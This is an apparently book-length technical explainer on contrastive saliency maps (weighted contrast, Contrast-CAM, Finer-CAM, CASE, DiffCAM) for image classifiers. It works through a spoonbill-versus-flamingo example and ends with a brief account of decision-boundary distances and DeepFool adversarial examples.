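∇p(P) = p(P) × (1 − p(P)) × [∇y(P) − Σ α(s) ∇y(s)].

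Wang and Wang call the expression in brackets the weighted contrast. It is the logit gradient of P minus the average of its rivals' logit gradients, weighted by their probabilities. Because the weights sum to one, a shared shift adds ∇g to both terms and cancels. The factor in front is a single number for the whole image, so it scales the gradient without changing its pattern.

For the spoonbill photograph, the rival weights are 0.260/0.295 = 0.881 for flamingo and 0.035/0.295 = 0.119 for crane. The weighted average of the rivals' channel weights is

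0.881 × (1, 1, 0) + 0.119 × (0, 1, 0) = (0.881, 1, 0),

and subtracting it from spoonbill's (1, 0.5, 1.5) leaves (0.119, −0.5, 1.5) for body, legs and bill. The pink body almost disappears because the flamingo shares it, and the little that remains is there because the crane doesn't. Long legs become evidence against a spoonbill: they raise its logit, but they raise both rivals' logits by twice as much. The bill keeps its full weight.

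The same substitution works for gradient times input and for Grad-CAM, since both are linear in the gradient. The program only has to backpropagate from p(P) instead of y(P), which still takes one backward pass. With Grad-CAM, the user should also omit the last step, which sets negative totals to zero, because the negative regions are those that favour the rival classes.

### Mean, maximum and weighted contrast

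Earlier work had subtracted the rival classes in other ways. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (Gu, Yang and Tresp, 2018) begins by showing that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) produces almost identical heatmaps when it explains the same photograph for its three most probable classes and for ten classes picked at random. The paper attributes this to the ReLUs and to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small region. Which pixels can receive any relevance depends on which ReLUs are active and which values max-pooling keeps, and these are the same whichever class is explained.

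Contrastive LRP makes one map for a class such as "zebra" and another for an opposite concept, "non-zebra". It then subtracts the second map from the first and sets negative values to zero. It constructs the opposite either by dividing the zebra score equally among all the other classes or by reversing the signs of zebra's last-layer weights. On a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, plain LRP highlighted both animals for either class, while contrastive LRP highlighted only the matching one.

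The numerical evidence is weaker. Gu and colleagues covered a patch of 9 by 9 pixels at the brightest point of each map and measured how much the class's activation fell. On VGG16, a 16-layer convolutional network, it fell by 0.371 for plain LRP, by 0.384 and 0.391 for the two contrastive versions, and by 0.081 for a random patch. Guided backpropagation produced the largest fall, 0.448, although it is poor at telling classes apart. The test therefore measures how well a map locates pixels that matter to the class's activation more than how well it locates pixels that distinguish that class from others.

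Dividing the score equally among the rivals gives mean contrast, which subtracts the average of their gradients. Maximum contrast subtracts only the gradient of the highest-scoring rival. The results below are for the running example, with the Grad-CAM values again multiplied by four and negative values kept.

| Starting point | Body, legs, bill | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
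|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoonbill logit | 1, 0.5, 1.5 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Mean contrast | 0.5, −0.5, 1.5 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum contrast | 0, −0.5, 1.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Weighted contrast | 0.119, −0.5, 1.5 | 6 | 0.48 | 0 | −1.52 |

Mean contrast leaves half of the body in the map because it gives the improbable crane the same weight as the flamingo. This problem gets worse as the number of classes grows. With 200 species, the one likely alternative makes up only 1/199 of the average, and Wang and Wang found that mean-contrast maps looked almost the same as ordinary Grad-CAM maps.

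Maximum contrast fails when three classes are plausible, because its maps for the top two are exact negatives of each other and neither reflects the third. In one of Wang and Wang's photographs, a bird's head supported both the first-ranked class, groove-billed ani, and the third-ranked, shiny cowbird. The weighted map showed that the head was stronger evidence for the cowbird, but the maximum-contrast map did not.

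*Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Iwana, Kuroki and Uchida, 2019) had already brought the same weighting into LRP by starting the backward pass from the softmax derivatives. In its explanation of the class "spider web", the spider almost vanished from the heatmap. That is reasonable if the question is why the network predicted "spider web" rather than another class, since a spider supports the spider classes more strongly. But a viewer could wrongly conclude that the spider had no effect on the prediction. The method did poorly when the object filled the picture or was a minor part of it.

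Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, built all three contrasts into Grad-CAM. They replaced y(P) with y(P) minus a summary of the rivals' logits, which is either their mean, their maximum or their log-sum-exp:

ln[(1/(C − 1)) × Σ exp(y(s))], where C is the number of classes.

The derivative of the log-sum-exp with respect to y(s) is α(s), so this version reproduces the weighted contrast without the factor p(P) × (1 − p(P)). The comparison of each version with ordinary Grad-CAM used 5,000 ImageNet images and four networks, with every heatmap first scaled to run from 0 to 1.

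| Version | Mean squared difference from Grad-CAM |
|---|---|
| Mean | Below 0.001 on all four networks |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.006 to 0.085 |
| Maximum | 0.031 to 0.094 |

Piland and colleagues count the mean version's closeness to Grad-CAM as an advantage and recommend it as a replacement. For a person who wants a contrast, this closeness is a drawback, because a map that matches Grad-CAM shows hardly any. The mean version does provide a logit map without the arbitrary shift. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) uses the same correction for GPT-2, a language model whose raw logit for the target word is around −100. A method that divided up that number would mostly be explaining the offset, so the average of all the logits has to be subtracted first.

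### Blurring tests on birds

Wang and Wang illustrated their method with a photograph from CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species. The network gave northern fulmar a probability of 0.731 and black-footed albatross 0.221, and the ordinary Grad-CAM maps for both classes highlighted the bird. They blurred every pixel with a negative value in the albatross map and ran the network again. With the weighted contrast, the albatross probability rose to 0.835 and the fulmar probability fell to 0.002. With ordinary Grad-CAM, the albatross probability dropped below 0.05, because the regions that supported albatross supported fulmar even more.

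They repeated the test on five collections (birds, aircraft, food, flowers and cars), using only images whose second-ranked class had a probability above 0.1. They measured relative probability, which is the probability of one of the top two classes divided by the sum of both. In their 2025 replication, Eriksson and colleagues ran the bird test on a VGG-16 with batch normalisation, which rescales activations. They blurred the same number of pixels for both methods so that neither would benefit from marking a larger area. The table shows the relative probability of the second-ranked class.

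| Regions kept | Starting point | Wang and Wang | Eriksson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | – | 0.290 | 0.288 |
| Positive only | Logit | 0.406 | 0.461 |
| Positive only | Weighted contrast | 0.776 | 0.759 |
| Negative only | Logit | 0.418 | 0.402 |
| Negative only | Weighted contrast | 0.137 | 0.199 |

The logit maps barely separate evidence for the second class from evidence against it. In the replication, keeping the positive regions raised the second class's share from 0.288 to 0.461, but keeping the negative regions also raised it, to 0.402. With the weighted maps, keeping the positive regions raised the share and keeping the negative regions lowered it.

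Eriksson and colleagues object that all of these results are measured by the class probability, and that a method which differentiates the probability could be expected to do best on that measure. The objection applies most strongly to a further experiment with nine networks, in which Wang and Wang changed each pixel very slightly in the direction of the gradient's sign. Small changes that follow the gradient of a probability raise that probability, so a method that uses this gradient is almost guaranteed to succeed in the experiment. The replicators confirmed the pattern after correcting a printed equation and setting the limit on the change to three times the published value, which was the limit the original team had used.

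The bird results are more informative because blurring half a bird is a much larger change, and a gradient at the original image doesn't guarantee the effect of a change that large. They show that weighted maps find regions that affect the relative scores of two close candidates, but not that such maps are better at finding everything that contributes to a class's score.

The replicators could not match the published heatmaps. In their versions, the ordinary Grad-CAM maps had far larger negative areas than positive ones for every selected image, while Wang and Wang had reported the reverse. The cause is unclear because Wang and Wang's 2022 paper doesn't specify how they drew the maps. The replicators add that the bird in the albatross example has the wrong label, though the measured changes in probability don't depend on it. They also note that the Grad-CAM paper had already mentioned differentiating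 the probability, and they see Wang and Wang's contribution as explaining what that computes.

### The case for logits

The factor p(P) × (1 − p(P)) has a maximum of 0.25, reached when the probability is one half. It is 0.208 for the spoonbill and would be 0.001 at a probability of 0.999. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, say the problem with using probabilities in Grad-CAM is that the gradient tends to vanish when the network is confident. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), which traces a language model's predictions to its components, starts from logits partly for the same reason.

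The shrinkage is often harmless for a single heatmap, because display software usually scales each map to its own maximum, which cancels the factor. It causes problems when the probability is so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, making 1 − p(P) zero, or when a program combines gradients from several inputs. In SmoothGrad, a noisy copy with a probability of 0.9 has a factor of 0.09, so it counts about 90 times as much as a copy with a probability of 0.999 and an equally strong weighted contrast.

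Changing the scale avoids this. The gradients of the log-probability and the log-odds, ln[p(P)/(1 − p(P))], are both multiples of the weighted contrast, with different factors.

| Starting point | Factor | At p = 0.705 | At p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | p × (1 − p) | 0.208 | 0.001 |
| Log-probability | 1 − p | 0.295 | 0.001 |
| Log-odds | 1 | 1 | 1 |

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) derives the last two rows for language models, where cross-entropy can suppress the signal from confidently predicted words and log-odds preserve it. The algebra is the same for images. A program can compute the log-odds directly from the logits, as y(P) − ln Σ exp(y(s)) over the rivals, without computing a probability that might round to 1. Lerma and Lucas tried log-probabilities with Grad-CAM and barely saw a difference from plain probabilities, as expected when only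 the factor changes. The difference was visible with a variant of Grad-CAM that collects gradients along a path of images, because the factor varies along the path.

Log-odds solve the problem of confidence, but logits may still suit some questions better. Someone who asks "Why spoonbill?" without a rival class in mind may want to know that the network responded to the pink body, which the weighted contrast almost entirely removes. Wang and Wang conclude that logit maps are better at locating the object, while probability maps highlight the contrast among classes.

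The choice also matters less when the second-ranked class is improbable. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the blurring test on images where that class had a probability below 0.1. The top class had an average relative probability of 0.985. Keeping only its positive regions left 0.981 with logits and 0.979 with the weighted contrast. Keeping only the negative regions gave 0.442 and 0.351, a smaller gap than in the earlier test. In such images the second class is often about as improbable as the third and fourth, so the rival weights spread over many classes whose gradients largely cancel, and the resulting map is close to the logit map.

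### A rule of choice

To show where the network found evidence for a class, the right output to differentiate is the class's logit minus the average of all the logits. The subtraction removes the arbitrary shift shared by all the logits and, in an ordinary network, hardly changes the explanation. To show why the network preferred the class to its alternatives in general, the right output is the log-odds, and the explanation should include the negative regions. If the person asking has named one alternative, the right output is the difference between the two logits, even when a confident network gives that alternative a tiny probability.

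Integrated Gradients is a partial exception. It follows a path from a baseline, where the network usually has low confidence, so a vanishing gradient at the photograph itself matters less, and Lerma and Lucas recommend probabilities for methods of this kind. With probabilities, the values assigned to the pixels add up to the change in probability between the baseline and the photograph, which is easier to interpret than a change in a logit. However, users should check which output their software uses. Models built with PyTorch, a common programming library, usually output logits, and Wang and Wang found that popular explanation tools apply Integrated Gradients to those logits, although its inventors meant it for the probability.

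## Explaining why one class was chosen rather than another

When a person names an alternative class, Q, the heatmap should show only what separates the chosen class, P, from Q. In 2020, Prabhushankar and colleagues proposed a way to make such a heatmap without retraining the model or using a picture of Q. The method, which AlRegib and Prabhushankar call Contrast-CAM, differs from Grad-CAM only in that the backward pass starts from a loss instead of a logit.

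### From a loss to a heatmap

The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the image through the network and record the predicted class, P.
2. Choose Q and compute the cross-entropy loss as if Q were the correct label.
3. Backpropagate this loss to the activation maps of the last convolutional layer.
4. Average the gradient over the cells of each channel to get one weight per channel.
5. Multiply each activation map by its channel's weight, combine the results and enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

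The 2020 paper defines contrast using the gradient of a loss with respect to the network's weights. Weights aren't arranged like the pixels of an image, so the heatmap uses the gradient of the same loss with respect to the activation maps.

In a network like the running example, where one layer of class weights follows the averaging, a short derivation shows what this gradient contains. Write w(c) for the list of channel weights of class c, and z for the pooled values. The loss is

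L = −ln p(Q) = −y(Q) + ln Σ exp(y(i)), summed over all classes i.

The derivative of y(Q) with respect to z is w(Q). The derivative of the logarithm is the average of all the classes' weights, each counted in proportion to its probability. Therefore

∂L/∂z = Σ p(i) w(i) − w(Q) = Σ p(i) × (w(i) − w(Q)).

The last step works because the probabilities sum to one, so w(Q) equals Σ p(i) w(Q). When the network is confident, p(P) is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so the result is approximately w(P) − w(Q), the gradient of the difference between the two logits. If more layers follow the last convolution, the gradient of each logit replaces its weights and the rest of the derivation is the same.

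For the spoonbill photograph, with flamingo as Q, the difference between the logits has weights (1, 0.5, 1.5) − (1, 1, 0) = (0, −0.5, 1.5) for body, legs and bill. The table compares this difference with two versions of the loss. As before, the cell values are multiplied by four and include negatives.

| Starting point | Body, legs, bill | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
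| Spoonbill logit minus flamingo logit | 0, −0.5, 1.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Loss with flamingo as the label | −0.035, −0.353, 1.058 | 4.23 | −0.14 | 0 | −1.55 |
| Loss with spoonbill as the label | −0.035, 0.147, −0.442 | −1.77 | −0.14 | 0 | 0.45 |

In the logit difference, the pink body cancels because it supports both birds equally. The bill remains as evidence for the spoonbill, and the long legs appear as evidence for the flamingo. The loss with flamingo as the label gives nearly the same map, with values about 70 per cent as large, because p(P) is 0.705. The small negative value in the top right comes from the crane, which has a probability of 0.035 and no weight on pink.

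This small discrepancy grows when a third class is plausible. Suppose P has a probability of 0.4, and Q and a third class R have 0.3 each. The gradient of the loss is then 0.4 × (w(P) − w(Q)) + 0.3 × (w(R) − w(Q)), so almost half of the weight is on the comparison with R. This gradient is the weighted contrast of the previous section, computed for Q and with its sign reversed. The resulting map explains why the network did not choose Q, regardless of the alternative, whereas the logit difference compares only P and Q, the two classes that the person named.

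### Setting Q equal to P

The procedure allows a user to choose the predicted class as Q. The loss is then the ordinary training loss for the predicted class, and its gradient marks whatever would make that class less probable. In the last row of the table, the bill's value becomes negative and only the cell with the long legs is positive, so the map shows evidence for the spoonbill's rivals.

Prabhushankar and colleagues tried this on a well-known test photograph of a dog and a cat, which the network classified as a bull-mastiff. The heatmap highlighted the cat. They interpret the highlighted region as what keeps the network from predicting bull-mastiff with full confidence. The formula supports this reading, because a cat raises the logits of the cat classes, which lowers the probability of bull-mastiff. They did not test this interpretation directly by covering the cat to see whether that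 probability rose.

The gradient in a map of this kind contains the factor 1 − p(P), which shrinks as the network becomes more confident. Display software that scales every map to its own maximum hides this change and would show the cat just as red. The user should therefore check the probability or the unscaled values before concluding that the cat confused the network much.

### The cases in the 2020 paper

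The paper's examples come from VGG-16. For "Why bull-mastiff, rather than boxer?", the map highlighted the dog's snout. In a seismic image, it followed the fault when the alternative was a salt dome. AlRegib and Prabhushankar note that a viewer could think the ordinary Grad-CAM map showed the salt dome. On a no-right-turn sign, the contrastive map marked where the bottom of the arrow was missing. It marked the roof in a comparison of a convertible with a coupé, and the Bugatti's sloping bonnet in comparisons with an Audi and a Volvo, which have boxier bonnets.

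AlRegib and Prabhushankar describe the boxer contrast a little differently, with both the bull-mastiff's heavy jowls and the cat counting against a boxer. The loss probably explains why the cat appears in a contrast between two breeds of dog. Any probability the network assigns to a cat class brings in a term p(cat) × (w(cat) − w(boxer)), which highlights the cat. The difference between the two dog logits has no such term, so it would highlight the cat only if the cat's features supported one breed more than the other.

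The method also works for a network that outputs a number. Prabhushankar and colleagues applied it to one that scores the quality of a compressed photograph from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the original. P is now the score, Q is any other number, and the loss is the squared error, (P − Q)². A photograph of a lighthouse scored 0.58. The answer to "Why 0.58, rather than 0.75?" highlighted distortions in the lighthouse, and the answer to "Why 0.58, rather than 1?" also highlighted the cliff and parts of the sky. Ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted nearly the whole picture.

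The derivative of the squared error, 2 × (P − Q) × ∇P, casts doubt on the paper's interpretation that the two maps show different reasons. For any single score, changing Q rescales the map or reverses its sign without changing its pattern. Going from 0.75 to 1 makes the map about 2.5 times as strong. The network scores the picture patch by patch, so the factor may vary between patches, and it would change sign for a patch with a score between 0.75 and 1. The maps were also drawn without scaling, so faint regions could have become visible simply because the whole map grew stronger.

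All this evidence consists of pictures, and anyone who knows that a coupé has a fixed roof will find a highlighted roof convincing, whether or not the network used it. The paper contains no measurements of whether a highlighted region affects the choice between P and Q. Its stated aim is only to show that contrastive explanations are needed and how descriptive they are.

### Signs and missing features

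It is easy to get the sign of a contrast map wrong. If a program starts from the flamingo logit minus the spoonbill logit, the running example gives −6, 0, 0 and 2, and only the long legs remain after the usual removal of negative values. Captioned "Why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?", this map would present the best evidence for a flamingo as the reason for choosing the spoonbill. The same mistake can occur with the loss, because training moves against the gradient while the explanation needs the gradient itself. A quick check is to add up the map's values before removing the negative ones. In a network with one linear layer after the averaging and no bias terms, the sum should be positive whenever P has the higher logit.

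For quality scores, the sign also depends on Q. If Q is higher than P, positive regions lower the score, and if Q is lower, they raise it. Prabhushankar and colleagues used different colours for the two cases.

Even with the right sign, removing negative values hides the evidence for the other class. The 2020 description keeps these values, but the 2022 version sets them to zero, as Grad-CAM does. On the spoonbill photograph, this would leave the bill and delete the legs, so the viewer wouldn't learn that the network had found any evidence for a flamingo. Showing positive and negative values in two colours, one for each class, solves the problem.

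AlRegib and Prabhushankar also reverse the sign of P's own gradient to make a map for questions such as "What if the bullmastiff was not in the image?". This map highlights features that lower P's logit, such as those of the cat. None of the channels in the running example lowers the spoonbill's logit, so the map would be blank. It doesn't show what the network would predict without the bird, because that requires changing the image.

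A contrast map can also fail to show that a feature's absence affected the choice. Suppose water hides the spoonbill's legs, so the leg channel has no response. The gap between the spoonbill and flamingo logits widens from 1 to 1.5, because the flamingo logit falls more. Yet the legs contribute nothing to the heatmap, because the channel's weight is multiplied by an activation of zero. The map can therefore mark a missing arrow or the lack of an S-shaped neck only if some channel responds to what is there instead, such as a blank patch or a straight neck.

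### Subtracting similar classes

Later methods tested contrasts numerically, mostly on species and car models that look alike. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, subtract part of a similar class's logit:

y(P) − γ × y(Q), where γ is the comparison strength.

A strength of 0 gives ordinary Grad-CAM, and a strength of 1 gives the full logit difference. The default is 0.6, and the final map uses the average channel weights from comparisons with the three most similar classes. Comparing the spoonbill with only the flamingo at a strength of 0.6 gives weights of (0.4, −0.1, 1.5) and cell values of 6, 1.6, 0 and 1.2. The body fades but stays visible, which helps a viewer see where the bird is.

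The subtraction fully cancels the shared shift in the logits only at a strength of 1. At 0.6, the map keeps 40 per cent of the shift. If an engineer again raises the body weight by 3 for every bird, the value in the top right rises from 1.6 to 6.4 and exceeds the value at the bill, even though no prediction has changed.

Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on top of CLIP, a network that had learned to match pictures with captions. These are their results on the bird collection CUB-200:

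| Measure | Grad-CAM | With Finer-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Share of heat inside a box around the bird | 0.582 | 0.629 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Relative drop after masking the top 5 per cent of pixels | 0.101 | 0.112 |

The deletion score, which tracks the class's probability as a program removes pixels in order of their heat, didn't improve. The relative drop measures the contrast more directly, because it is the fall in P's probability minus the fall in the most similar class's probability, but its gain is modest. The improvement in localisation is harder to interpret because a box encloses the whole bird, so a map can score higher by losing heat in the background without finding the mark that separates two species. The share rose only from 0.561 to 0.565 on photographs of cars. The classifier was also weak, with 58.4 per cent accuracy on CUB-200.

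The timing of the subtraction matters. Zhang and colleagues subtract the weights before removing negative values, and found that subtracting two finished heatmaps gives noisy results. Suppose a cell's total is −1 for P and −3 for Q. The difference is 2 in P's favour, but both finished maps have zero there, so subtracting them gives zero. Scaling the maps before subtracting them adds another error. If a program divides the spoonbill map (6, 4, 0, 6) and the flamingo map (0, 4, 0, 8) by their own maxima, the difference is (1, 0.17, 0, 0), so the shared body reappears and the legs vanish.

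Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, avoid both problems by subtracting unscaled HiResCAM maps with their negative values intact. They call the results ContrastiveCAMs, and developed them in order to train networks that rely less on the background. If the final layer is linear and has no bias terms, the maps of P against every class c determine P's probability:

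p(P) = 1 / Σ exp(−D(c)), summed over all classes,

where D(c) is the sum of the cells in the map of P against c. For the spoonbill the sums are 0 against itself, 1 against the flamingo and 3 against the crane, which gives 1 / (1 + 0.368 + 0.050) = 0.705, as it should. A single-class map determines only a logit. Setpal and Liu add that a cell with zeros in all of P's maps has no influence on the prediction. This is true of cells in the last activation maps, but the pixels underneath can still affect neighbouring cells, because the filters of earlier layers overlap.

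### Removing a shared direction

In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) first tested whether existing heatmaps change with the class. For each image that a network classified correctly, they made one map for its first-ranked class and one for its second, then measured how many of the hottest 5 per cent of pixels the maps shared. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, they found no evidence in three of four convolutional networks that the typical overlap was below half. The exception was DenseNet-201, where Grad-CAM passed the test at the last convolution but failed it at the normalisation layer just before the pooling.

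CASE starts with the gradient of P's logit, g, and the average gradient, m, of the three classes that the network most often confuses with P on a set of validation images. It then removes the part of g that points in the same direction as m:

g − [(g · m) / (m · m)] × m.

With the flamingo as the only rival, g is (1, 0.5, 1.5) and m is (1, 1, 0). The dot products g·m and m·m are 1.5 and 2, so CASE subtracts 0.75 × m and leaves (0.25, −0.25, 1.5). The body keeps a quarter of its weight although it favours neither bird. The projection isolates what is unusual about P's gradient, which is similar but not identical to what raises P above Q. A shift shared by all the logits also changes the result.

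CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks. But the test only measures how much two maps differ, so two random maps would pass easily, sharing about 5 per cent of their hottest pixels. Williamson and colleagues therefore also masked the hottest pixels and measured the fall in the predicted class's probability. On ResNet-50 it fell by 0.141 with CASE and 0.136 with Grad-CAM, a difference that could be due to chance. On VGG-19 it fell by 0.132 with CASE and 0.154 with LayerCAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each cell separately. Williamson and colleagues' explanation is that the features that best separate two classes need not be those that contribute most to the network's confidence.

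### Comparing with real examples of Q

Every method so far takes its idea of Q from the network's own weights. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *DiffCAM*, use a group of real images instead, for example all the flamingos in a training set. They average each image's activation maps to get its pooled values and look for the combination of channels that best separates the photograph from the group:

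weights = S⁻¹ (z − m),

where m is the group's average and S describes how much its members vary. A channel counts for more if the photograph differs from the group in a feature on which the group's members agree. Miller reports a similar idea from Hesslow, who analysed an explanation as a comparison between an object and a reference class that lacks one of its properties.

Suppose that flamingo photographs have average pooled values of (2, 2, 0) and vary equally and independently in each channel. DiffCAM's weights are then proportional to (0, −1, 1), which again removes the body and contrasts the bill with the legs. But DiffCAM doesn't use the classifier's weights. It would highlight the bill even if the classifier ignored bills, because the photograph differs from flamingos there. DiffCAM shows how the network's features for this image differ from those for other images, which may not be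 why the network chose P. Li and colleagues consider it an advantage that DiffCAM doesn't need the classifier's weights, because they can also apply it to networks that have no classes.

One evaluation compared the highlighted regions with annotations of the parts in which bird species differ. For similar species, DiffCAM had a precision of 0.61 and a recall of 0.17, and GALORE, an older method that combines heatmaps, had 0.60 and 0.16, so both missed most of the annotated differences. A more distinctive use of DiffCAM is to compare an image with its own class. When a network misread handwritten zeros, mostly as sixes, the maps marked breaks in the loop and stray curves or dots.

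### Choosing Q

The choice of Q can matter more than the choice of method. Prabhushankar and colleagues made a map for each of the 999 alternatives to bull-mastiff in ImageNet and found that most looked alike. The map highlighted the dog's face whether the alternative was a golf ball or a minibus, because a class that has nothing in common with the picture subtracts nothing from the map. If the running example had a minibus class with zero weights on all three channels, the contrast would be 6, 4, 0 and 6, which is the ordinary Grad-CAM map for the spoonbill. With the crane as Q it is 6, 4, 0 and 2, and the pink body still appears. "Why spoonbill, rather than fox?" likewise highlights the whole bird in AlRegib and Prabhushankar's illustration. This explanation is correct, but a viewer who expects a fine distinction may mistake the whole body for one.

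*Contrastive Concept Importance* (Visser, Roberts and Hammer, 2026) compares near and remote alternatives using concepts, which are recurring patterns of activation that a program extracts from images of a class. It applies Integrated Gradients to the difference between two logits, using ten concepts per class, and splits each concept's score into its effects on the two logits. Several of the concepts that mattered most for "beagle" also raised the logit of "English foxhound" considerably, so their effects partly cancelled. More of the beagle concepts kept a positive score against the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the network confuses with beagles less often. Comparing a class with a near alternative therefore leaves less evidence to show, but the remaining evidence is specific to that pair.

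To test the scores, Visser and colleagues removed two concepts at a time for 202 pairs of classes. Removing the concepts with the highest contrastive scores shifted the logit difference further in the predicted direction than removing random concepts did. The advantage over an ordinary single-class ranking was clearest for concepts that favoured Q. The researchers warn against relying on the exact size of the scores, because the concepts reproduce the network's activations only approximately.

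The network's ranking of classes is an obvious source for Q. Zhang and colleagues compared several ranks on Birds-525, a collection of 525 species:

| P compared with | Deletion score (lower is better) | Relative drop (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No other class | 0.079 | 0.174 |
| Second-ranked class | 0.079 | 0.198 |
| Third-ranked class | 0.080 | 0.178 |
| Fourth-ranked class | 0.081 | 0.174 |
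| Three similar classes combined | 0.076 | 0.192 |

By the fourth rank, the contrast does no better than plain Grad-CAM on either measure. Zhang and colleagues point out that choosing the second-ranked class directly optimises the relative drop, which partly explains its lead on that measure.

The second-ranked class can still be the wrong one to compare against when a picture contains several objects. *Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph showing a cello beside a guitar. The network's five highest probabilities are 0.839 for cello, 0.081 for acoustic guitar, 0.036 for banjo, 0.021 for violin and 0.008 for electric guitar. Comparing cello with acoustic guitar mainly shows where the cello is. To find out why the network called that object a cello, one has to compare cello with violin, the fourth-ranked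 class.

Xie and colleagues find such competitors by running the network on its training images and recording which classes tend to appear together among its top guesses. A clustering program then groups these classes. For the photograph above, it puts cello and violin in one group and the guitars and the banjo in the other. One set of heatmaps contrasts the two groups, and another contrasts the classes within each group. Between cello and violin, the bottom of the body supported cello and the middle of the strings supported violin. Because the groups reflect which classes the network confuses, their members don't always look alike. For example, "mouse" and "computer keyboard" are grouped together because the two objects often appear in the same picture.

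On 10,000 ImageNet images, Xie and colleagues removed the pixels that each map scored highest and tracked the probability of a class multiplied by one minus the probability of its rivals in the group. This product should fall quickly if the map has found the pixels that distinguish the class from its rivals. With ResNet-50 and Grad-CAM, the area under the curve was 0.0075 for separate maps of each class, 0.0072 for contrasts with all the other top classes at once, and 0.0058 for the two-stage method.

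Participants were also asked to match two heatmaps to two labels. Each of two groups had 60 participants, divided among three types of heatmap. The study used an older version of the one-stage contrast, which multiplies one class's map by the inverse of the other's.

| Heatmaps | Postgraduates in machine learning | First-year undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| One per class, without contrast | 0.45 | 0.40 |
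| One-stage contrast | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Two-stage contrast | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Guessing would give 0.5, so the ordinary heatmaps were useless for this task. The heatmaps came from RISE, which covers random parts of the image and records how the output changes, so the study didn't test gradients. The result is evidence that people can read a well-chosen contrast, but not that they can use one to tell when the network is wrong.

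If the network has made a known mistake, the true class is the natural choice for Q, the alternative class. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) examines a cactus wren that a network had labelled *Geococcyx*, the genus of the roadrunners. Replacing features to shift the prediction showed that the head supported the wrong label and the area around the feet supported the right one. In teaching, Q can be the answer a learner is likely to give. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compares this approach with randomly chosen alternatives.

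If nobody has named an alternative, the closest class that could apply to the same object is a good default. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of this family of heatmaps, also recommends the closest alternative for fine-grained classes. Software should print the name of Q beside the map and let the user change it, since a second contrast requires only one more backward pass. The variation among maps for different choices of Q may also be informative, and *VOICE* (2024) uses it to measure uncertainty.

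## What gradients show about the decision boundary and the learned features

A contrast map shows which features favour P over Q, but not how much those features would have to change before the network switched. The gradient of the logit difference also helps estimate this change as the input's distance from the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the two highest-scoring classes tie.

### The distance to a tie

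Write d for the logit difference y(P) − y(Q) and ∇d for its gradient. A small change δ alters d by about ∇d · δ. The shortest change that brings d to zero points straight against the gradient, because any sideways movement adds length without lowering d. This gives

δ = −d × ∇d / ‖∇d‖², with length d / ‖∇d‖,

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares. At a tie, ∇d is perpendicular to the surface on which P and Q have equal logits, and mathematicians call it the surface's normal.

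When the spoonbill is compared with the flamingo, d is 1 and ∇d is (0, −0.5, 1.5) for body, legs and bill. The table starts from the pooled values (2, 1, 1) and gives the results for both rival classes.

| Rival | Logit difference | Length of gradient | Distance | Nearest tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | 1 | 1.58 | 0.63 | (2, 1.2, 0.4) |
| Crane | 3 | 1.87 | 1.60 | (1.14, 1.43, −0.29) |

At the nearest input where the flamingo's logit equals the other bird's, both logits are 3.2. The body feature stays at 2 because it supports both birds equally, while the bill feature decreases and the leg feature increases.

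The tie with the crane has a bill value of −0.29, which no image can produce because a pooled value can't be negative after a ReLU. The nearest possible tie is (0.8, 1.6, 0), at a distance of 1.67. At both points, the flamingo's logit is higher than the spoonbill's and the crane's, so the network would have switched to "flamingo" before the spoonbill and crane tied. The distance to the decision boundary is the shortest of the distances to a tie with each rival.

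The formula is exact here because the last layer is linear. For a distance measured in pixels, it is only a local estimate, because that distance depends on all the earlier layers too. Each image turns some of the network's ReLUs on and others off, and the network is linear only while this pattern stays the same. The formula gives the distance to the tie as if the pattern never changed. If d were the saturated function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) from the discussion of Integrated Gradients, the gradient at x = 2 would be zero and the estimated distance infinite, although the tie is at x = 0, only 2 away.

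### DeepFool and adversarial examples

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, dealt with these bends by repeating the calculation. At each step, their program computes the logit difference and its gradient for every rival class, picks the rival with the shortest estimated distance and moves the image to the estimated tie. It stops when the label changes. The steps can settle on the tie without crossing it, so the program lengthens the total change by 2 per cent at the end. In the running example, one step reaches the tie with the flamingo and the extra 2 per cent changes the label. In a deep network the search may miss the shortest route, so the length it finds is an upper limit on the true distance.

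For GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, the average change it found had an L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared values) equal to 0.19 per cent of the image's. The figure was 2.3 per cent for a network trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, and 20 per cent for one that reads handwritten digits. An adversarial example is an image changed so slightly that it looks the same to a person but gets a different label from the network.

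A faster method takes a single step, changing every pixel by the same amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. It needed changes of 4.7 per cent to fool GoogLeNet on 90 per cent of the images. These changes are larger partly because changing all pixels equally is inefficient under this measure of length, and partly because the slower method recalculates the gradient.

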